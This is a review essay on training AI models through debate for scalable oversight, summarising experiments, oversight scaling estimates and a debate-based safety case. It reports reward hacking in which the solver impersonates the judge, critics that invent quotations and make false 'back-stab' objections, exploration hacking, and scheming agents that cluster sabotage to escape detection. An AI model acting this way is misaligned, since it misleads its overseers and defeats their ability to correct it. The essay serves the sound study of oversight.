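An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is correct, 0 means that the verdicts have no correlation with the truth, and −1 means that every verdict is wrong. If Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 60 of her right solutions and 10 of her wrong ones, the MCC is 0.52. Later, she still solves 70, but the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 26 wrong ones. Her average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.94 without any improvement in her mathematics, but the MCC has dropped to 0.20. The MCC would also drop if Bob persuaded the judge to reject right solutions.

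Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. But MCC could also fall without hacking, because a better solver may make subtler mistakes that an honest judge finds harder to spot. A fall in MCC is much stronger evidence of hacking if the solver's accuracy falls too.

The MCC and Alice's accuracy both fell when she trained without Bob, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as an opponent, Alice did not learn to impersonate others, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The MCC stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy levelled off near its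 peak instead of declining.

### The 45% figure

Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.63% when she trained alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth.

The gap is small, so 45% of it is only 2.1 percentage points. The 45% is also imprecise, since it would fall to 23% if debate's peak were really 73.69%, the bottom of its 95% interval. The upper limit comes from a single training run, while Alice alone had three runs and debate had four. Kenton and colleagues also note that treating several attempts at the same problem as independent makes their statistics overconfident.

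The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find each peak. A developer who had only the judge's verdicts would see Alice's reward still rising and keep training, and without Bob her accuracy would fall. Debate reached its peak more slowly, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train Bob.

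They also matched versions of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved during roughly the first 40% of training and Bob during the first 25%. The results showed no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues feared in 2018, in which debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The judge was biased towards longer arguments, so in early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques grew until he won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed, probably because if Bob wins whatever she writes, she gets no more reward for a right solution than for a wrong one and so learns nothing about mathematics.

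Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. The limits applied only to what the judge read, so Bob could still reason at length in private. But Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error by Alice, and the limit then makes the error harder for the judge to catch.

Despite the limit, Bob learned to dispute correct solutions. The default prompt told him to confirm them, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because a concession gave Alice the reward. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won him a majority of the judge's votes.

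In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that Bob can lie without the protocol failing, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer and Bob only has to make that answer better. This defence is reasonable for Alice's mathematics, but Alice and Bob are the same model, and the experiment did not measure whether practising false objections affects the model's honesty on other tasks.

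The researchers also tested whether Bob could learn to be useful when rewarded for truth instead of victory. With Alice's solutions fixed, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When the researchers rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues had argued that a critic helps when it classifies solutions better than the judge does. Here the critic could learn to classify solutions but struggled to convey its classifications to the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic or because the judge rarely changed its initial verdict.

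### Weaker judges and orders to mislead

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Alice alone now hacked the judge sooner, and a single critique from Bob protected it much less than before. The MCC fell most with Alice alone, less with a critique from Bob, and least when Alice could reply to the critique. With her reply, the MCC started lower than it had with the standard judge and a single critique, but it fell at about the same rate, and Alice's accuracy was almost as high. The extra round had brought no advantage with the standard judge.

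The verdicts improved even though the arguments did not. Bob invented quotations when arguing to the weakened judge and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides. This is some evidence for the original argument that a reply protects against false objections, although the transcripts offer little evidence that the debaters were trying to inform the judge.

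In another set of runs, Alice was prompted to give a wrong answer. At first she did, sometimes with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the prompt, and her accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the normal runs. This happened with or without Bob, so the reward alone was enough to override the instruction. Debate again helped by limiting hacking afterwards. When both debaters were prompted to mislead the weakened judge, Alice still reached about her normal peak, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse.

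Disobeying a prompt is a mild test, and Kenton and colleagues did not try debate on a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

### Critics that learned to make false objections

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Research update*. They trained a proposer and a critic on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Both roles used Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. Debates lasted two or four turns, and the critic spoke last.

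With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate than when it trained without a critic, though less accurate than when it trained on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the procedures gave similar results. But in the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the verdicts got much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, then used its last turn to declare it wrong, which the researchers call a back-stab strategy. The same trend appeared more slowly with the Qwen judge.

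The proposer could keep improving under such a judge because training compared the reward for each of eight attempts at a problem with the average for all eight. Suppose half of the attempts are right, and the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.125, so a right solution earns on average 0.075 more than that and a wrong one 0.075 less. Training still favours right solutions, even though the judge rejects four out of five of them, and would lose this signal only if the judge accepted right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

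Wells and colleagues urge caution about the gain in accuracy because they trained each procedure only once and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer alone. The evidence for the false objections is stronger, since they appeared with both judges and the researchers read the transcripts.

### Whether easier problems explain the difference

Kenton and colleagues point to saturation as a key difference between the two studies. They say the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that Kenton and colleagues used still had a lot of room to improve in both roles.

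Saturation could encourage false objections. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic has a real error to report in only one debate in 20, and has to find another way to win the rest. But the studies differed in other ways too.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems at the start | About two-thirds solved | Mostly solved, according to Kenton and colleagues |
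| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or more than 500 words |
| Who speaks last | Bob, or Alice if she can reply | The critic |
| Judge's verdicts during training | Stable for most of training | More rejections of right solutions |

The DeepMind experiments suggest that saturation is not the whole explanation. On the same unsaturated problems, Bob dominated the game when he had no word limit. With a limit but a weakened judge, he went back to fabricating evidence. A long critique or a weak judge was therefore enough to produce the behaviour that Wells and colleagues saw. In their own experiments, the Qwen judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so its task was more saturated than the Llama judge's, yet it was harder to hack.

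Wells and colleagues blame the rules for hacking, because they always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. Bob had both advantages in the main DeepMind experiment, and the verdicts stayed stable, so these rules do not make hacking inevitable. Under them, the main defences are probably the judge's ability and the word limit. Nobody has properly tested DeepMind's explanation by varying the difficulty of the problems while keeping the judge, the word limit and the turn order the same.

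Changing the rules might also help. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is false, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They are unsure whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or a series of subtler tricks. More elaborate rules bring their own difficulties, as Guan and Hou found when they tried to train models with prover-estimator debate.

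### Whether the critic has to be trained

Both studies assume that the critic should improve along with the solver. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption without training a solver or a critic. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every pair. The researchers then calculated which solution a proposer would choose to win against an average critique, and which it would choose against the strongest of several.

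Suppose a right solution has an 80%, 70% or 60% chance of winning, depending on which of three critiques is made against it, and a wrong solution has a 90%, 90% or 40% chance. The wrong solution is more likely to win against a random critique, with an average chance of 73% compared with 70%, but the right one is more likely to win against the strongest critique, by 60% to 40%. A stronger critic therefore helps if wrong solutions have a weakness that only the best critiques expose.

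When the proposer chose the solution that the judge liked best, its accuracy fell on programming problems but rose by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the fall in programming and made the proposer more accurate overall. Selecting the strongest critiques produced no further gain that the researchers could distinguish from chance. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on the programs and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in the language Lean. Giving the proposer more tokens to think with did not explain the gains on programs and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

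Gould and colleagues call their evidence on the critic inconclusive. Their sample was small, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to matter. To save money, they also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Without it, a critic sometimes reported several nonexistent errors before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs, debates with frozen critics did no better than training Alice alone, so they inferred that Bob had to train with her. They gave no detailed results for those runs, so the disagreement remains open. The two findings may also be compatible, because training can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, while selection cannot. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems,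 the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might handle an ordinary model's mistakes but fail against a model that has learned such a trick.

### What sets the pace of hacking

Kenton and colleagues state that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Their weakened judge was easier to hack, but the model it judged stayed the same, so weakening the judge also widened the gap between them. Either the judge's own ability or the gap could explain the result.

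Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using 12 combinations of solver and judge and no critic. The judge's ability was measured by AUC, the probability that it scores a random right solution above a random wrong one. Hacking was measured by the fooled share, which is the rise in the proportion of wrong solutions the judge accepts, divided by the proportion it rejected at first. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later, the fooled share is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The table gives the six combinations in which the judge was also a Qwen2.5 model.

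| Solver | Judge | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | Share fooled in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.885 | 192 | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 21 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |

The figure of 192 steps is an extrapolation, since three of the four runs never reached the halfway mark.

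The size gap between judge and solver does not seem to determine how quickly the judge is fooled. The 3B judge was six times the size of the 0.5B solver, while the 7B judge was about five times the size of the 1.5B solver. Yet the 3B judge was half fooled 3.5 times sooner and ended up accepting far more errors. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen in advance, gave a similar result.

These comparisons are good evidence against a simple version of the gap explanation, at least for judges no smaller than the solver. The evidence that the judge's ability determines speed is weaker. Over all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but the link between AUC and speed could be due to chance. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the fooled share ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo, so size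 alone did not protect a judge from being fooled. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it was about as good at the problems, so the study provides little evidence about judges weaker than the solver, the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent but contained ordinary mistakes. In one case, a solver correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, added them up to 31 instead of 41, and still convinced the 7B judge. None of the combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points. Training the 1.5B solver on the true answers raised its average accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more mathematics than it did from the judges' rewards.

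### Beyond checkable answers

All these researchers used mathematics problems, so they could tell when a judge was being fooled. Developers would use debate training for tasks where they cannot tell, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist on such tasks, because they cannot check the answer by calculation.

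The researchers did not train on the true answers, but having those answers made the method easier to design. They could check that a limit of 150 words preserved accuracy and that the gain was real. Without the answers, a developer would still notice if Bob won every debate, but would find it much harder to notice a critic who won half of them by pushing Alice towards answers that only sounded safe.

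Debate may be more useful than the mathematics results suggest, because the DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if Bob had found a bad step in the reasoning. Flawed reasoning can lead to a right answer, so the judge might then have to solve the whole problem itself. If the task were to judge the reasoning, one clearly explained error could be enough to decide the case.

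Without an answer key for moral arguments, researchers can still check whether a judge's preferences are consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. A preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. This removes one known bias, but a judge that always preferred the longer argument would still pass. According to the paper's subtitle, such training makes models "decisive but pliable". The method has no critic, so it does not show how debate would affect the same model.

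Kenton and colleagues propose testing debate on such tasks with small debaters and a small judge, and using the answers of a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as the correct ones. This would reveal tricks that fool the small judge, unless they also fool the more powerful model. Wang found that some wrong solutions that fooled a Qwen judge also fooled a Llama model that was not used in the training.

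## Whether debate keeps working as models outgrow their judges

Researchers who ask whether debate "scales" may be asking whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve, whether judges stay accurate as the gap in ability between them and the debaters widens, or whether debate can make a system behave safely when nobody can check its work.

The questions about better debaters and wider gaps overlap, because improving the debaters while the judge stays the same widens the gap. A gain in accuracy over a small range of gaps does not show what happens at wider ones. For example, a judge's accuracy could rise from 70% to 78% as the debaters improve, then drop to 55% once their arguments become too hard to follow. An experiment that stopped at 78% would not show the drop.

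Researchers can study both questions with problems whose answers they already know. For work that humans can't check, the evidence has to be indirect: proofs about the rules of debate, measurements of how training changes models, and limits on the damage a dishonest system could cause.

### Whether better debaters favour the truth

Khan and colleagues, and later Arnesen and colleagues, found that judges answering questions about stories they couldn't see became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge can be accurate with no oversight at all. In their example, a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. The judge would accept every lie but still usually be right, because current models usually choose the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did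 so on more than 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems.

They therefore measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

log(*p*) − log(*q*),

where *p* is the probability the judge gives the correct answer after a model argues for it, and *q* is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after a model argues for that instead. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1, so the advantage is zero and the model gains nothing from honesty.

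In a small test with 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o-mini judged debaters based on Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Arguing for the correct answer was a larger advantage in debate than in consultancy or with a single unopposed argument. The advantage was also larger with more able debaters, as measured by their expected scores.

That last correlation may be partly built into the measures. When identical debaters write at the same time, a judge who assigns the truth a probability of 0.8 must assign the lie 0.2, so the truth's advantage is log(0.8) − log(0.2), or 1.39. A model free to choose the higher-scoring side would argue for the truth and score log(0.8), or −0.22. If the judge assigned the truth only 0.6, the advantage would fall to 0.41 and the model's score to −0.51. Both figures depend on the same probability, so they fall together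 even if the debaters are no less able. The squared-error scores that the researchers used in the test have the same property. The correlation also appeared when a model argued unopposed, so it may have little to do with debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that the trend might not continue with superhuman models.

### A judge 400 points behind

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap between models and their judges widens. They used Elo ratings, the chess system that Khan and colleagues had used to rank debaters. On this scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

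Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each game, the researchers also paired models as overseer and opponent, and fitted ratings for each role to the results. They expected a model's game rating to rise with its general rating, unless the model was too weak to play at all or already played perfectly, as is possible in noughts and crosses. In those cases, a slight improvement in the model would not change its results.

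In the debate game, the debaters argued for assigned opposite answers over three rounds. The judge won by picking the correct answer; otherwise the debaters won. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings had higher game ratings as judges but about the same game ratings as debaters. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither judge nor debater game ratings changed much with general ratings.

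Engels and colleagues call the TruthfulQA result promising because it suggests that a specialised judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters. Their scoring makes this hard to establish because it counts both debaters as the judge's opponents, although one of them is arguing for the truth. In a more capable pair, the dishonest debater lies better, but the honest debater is also better at exposing the lies. The pair's rating could therefore stay level even if the dishonest debater could now easily beat an honest debater from a less capable pair.

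Their figures for a wide gap apply to a chain of oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. With two steps, a gap of 400 points becomes two gaps of 200, but both checks have to succeed. If each succeeds 75% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 56% of the time. For each game, the researchers used the fitted ratings to calculate the best number of steps and the chain's chance of success.

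| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player in six who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. At a gap of 400 points, debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, and the rate for debate levels off near 50%.

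If the debaters' rating really is level, however, the chance of success at any single step depends only on the judge. A wider gap would then be harmful only when it came from a weaker judge rather than stronger debaters. Wang's training experiments also suggested that what mattered was the judge's own ability rather than the difference in size. A developer could improve a model judge, but has much less room to improve a human one.

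The 51.7% is a calculation, since nobody ran the chains. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may not be independent. For example, a model that hid a flaw from one overseer would become the overseer at the next step. They also prompted models to deceive instead of training them to, and assumed that the two debaters would not collude against the judge. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, so a 400-point difference there may be a poor guide to the gap between a person and a system that is better at research than people are.

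Supervision also has to succeed repeatedly. If each of a series of independent checks fails with probability *f*, the chance of having had no failure drops to one half after

log(1/2) / log(1 − *f*)

checks. With *f* at 1%, that takes 69 checks. With *f* at 48.3%, the failure rate estimated for debate, it takes about one. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a requirement in American aviation for a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

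### A safety case with four claims

A supervisor who cannot prevent every error might still be able to keep a few errors from doing much harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Their example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and is only slightly better at it than people. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In a run of perhaps 12 hours, it does what would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The researchers focus on the risk that the agent sabotages its research, for instance by faking data. The company trains the agent through debate before it starts work and continues this training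 during the work.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The debate game rewards honesty | A proof about the protocol, and trials of human judgement | Arguments may be unstable and judges predictably wrong |
| Training finds near-optimal play | Rewards that level off, and evidence that the model has tried its best strategies | Nobody knows how to get that evidence |
| The behaviour persists in deployment | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Retraining comes too late if one mistake is disastrous |
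| Rare errors are tolerable | A count of the bad actions that sabotage would need | Errors may come in clusters |

Buhl and colleagues judge the rules of debate by comparing them with an imaginary procedure that examines every argument and reply, and consults a simulated human judge on every branch. Running the procedure would take far too much computation. Real debates have to reach nearly the same answers as this procedure would, and those answers have to be true. Prover-estimator debate is their candidate for matching the procedure, provided the arguments are stable.

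Even the exhaustive procedure could go wrong. Some truths may have no argument that a judge can follow, just as an experienced researcher may recognise a bad plan but be unable to explain why. A debater might also use a word in two senses, for example by establishing that a method is "reliable" because it passed the company's tests, then using "reliable" elsewhere to mean that it works on untested inputs. A judge who rules on only one subclaim would not notice the switch. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, which can penalise this kind of inconsistency.

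Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They are concerned about judges' systematic errors, not random ones. The company would also use a model to simulate the human judges, because people could not judge so many debates. That model would need to reproduce human judgements accurately and not collude with the debaters.

### Strategies that a model never tries

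The least supported part of the safety case is the claim that training finds near-optimal play. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so a model could deliberately avoid high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking.

Suppose Bob knows an objection that would expose Alice's false results but withholds it so that people won't learn of it. Alice keeps winning, both debaters' rewards level off, and training looks successful to the developer. In the DeepMind experiments, training overcame an instruction to give wrong answers, but only because the model sometimes gave right answers that training could reward. A model that was exploration hacking would avoid giving right answers.

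Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", evidence that an agent is not passing up much higher rewards. One of their ideas is to draw many answers from a weaker, trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. If the agent earns less, it is probably holding back. The test would miss strategies that the trusted model could not find.

Another proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. But the test relies on Bob to look for her weaknesses. If he is a copy of the same model and withholds his best objections, her reward will stay high anyway. Other proposals are to examine the model's internals for signs that further training would change its behaviour.

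With this approach, a developer would not need to define or detect scheming, but only to answer the more precise question of whether the model was giving up reward. That is the right question only if the rewards favour honesty, because exploring more thoroughly under a bad judge would help the model find better ways to mislead that judge.

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap". They assume that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to finding the best strategies, but call this "mostly a hunch". Training might fail for more ordinary reasons, as it did when Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate with small models.

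### Errors after deployment

A model can behave well in training and differently in use, either because it meets unfamiliar tasks or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues try to remove the difference between training and use by continuing to train the model after it is deployed. A debate assesses every action the model takes, and the developer retrains it at regular intervals. If the worst possible action would cost $1,000 and the developer retrained the model after every 50 actions, it could do at most $50,000 of damage between updates. The approach fails if a single action can cause a catastrophe.

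To decide how many errors are tolerable, the researchers assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They then compare the number of bad actions the agent is likely to take in one run with the number it would need to sabotage the research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, for an average of one per run, and sabotage would take ten bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in the same run would be about one in ten million.

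A scheming agent, however, would concentrate its errors in certain runs. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 100 bad actions, which is enough to sabotage ten of the runs. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, but an agent could sabotage one run in ten at random without coordinating. The safety case therefore needs to limit the number of errors in any single run, which an average error rate does not do.

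The company would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But if the judges all missed the same flaw, the paper could pass all five.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems could probably do great harm in a few actions, so the safety case would not cover them. One hope is that earlier systems, working under careful conditions, could do research that makes the later ones safe. Another possibility is to have debates assess many candidate actions before the agent carries one out.

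Safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have used them mainly to justify an existing system at the point of deployment. This is only partly true of Buhl and colleagues' work, which specifies the training, the data centre and the checks during use, and was written to guide research on future systems. But they develop the argument for only one hazard, research sabotage, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to separate arguments.

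### Irving and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Irving, an author of the 2018 proposal and the safety case, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The two began by naming beliefs each expected the other to reject (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

Yudkowsky started with superalignment, the problem of making systems behave as intended when they are far more capable than people. He expected it to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving, by then chief scientist of the new organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

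Yudkowsky's claim is about the people who have to solve the problem as well as the problem itself, so a correct theorem about debate would not refute it. A company would still have to find reliable judges, detect strategies that its models were withholding, and delay deployment if the evidence was too weak. The safety case does not refute the claim either, because it covers a system only slightly better than people. But it does describe a possible way to solve superalignment in stages, if early systems can be trusted to help with the research.

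Irving supports debate, but says in online comments that a protocol needs stable arguments and a first debater, Alice, who knows how to answer the claims correctly. He also thinks that later experiments have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more trials with people and for datasets designed to reveal the problem. The lack of such arguments in most experiments therefore gives little support to either side.

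### Use by developers

None of the studies described here reports that a developer used debate to train a released model. Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs were experiments on mathematics problems. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debate between models before a human judge as a research agenda. The talk credits a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up.

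Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. Those commitments do not require the companies to use debate.
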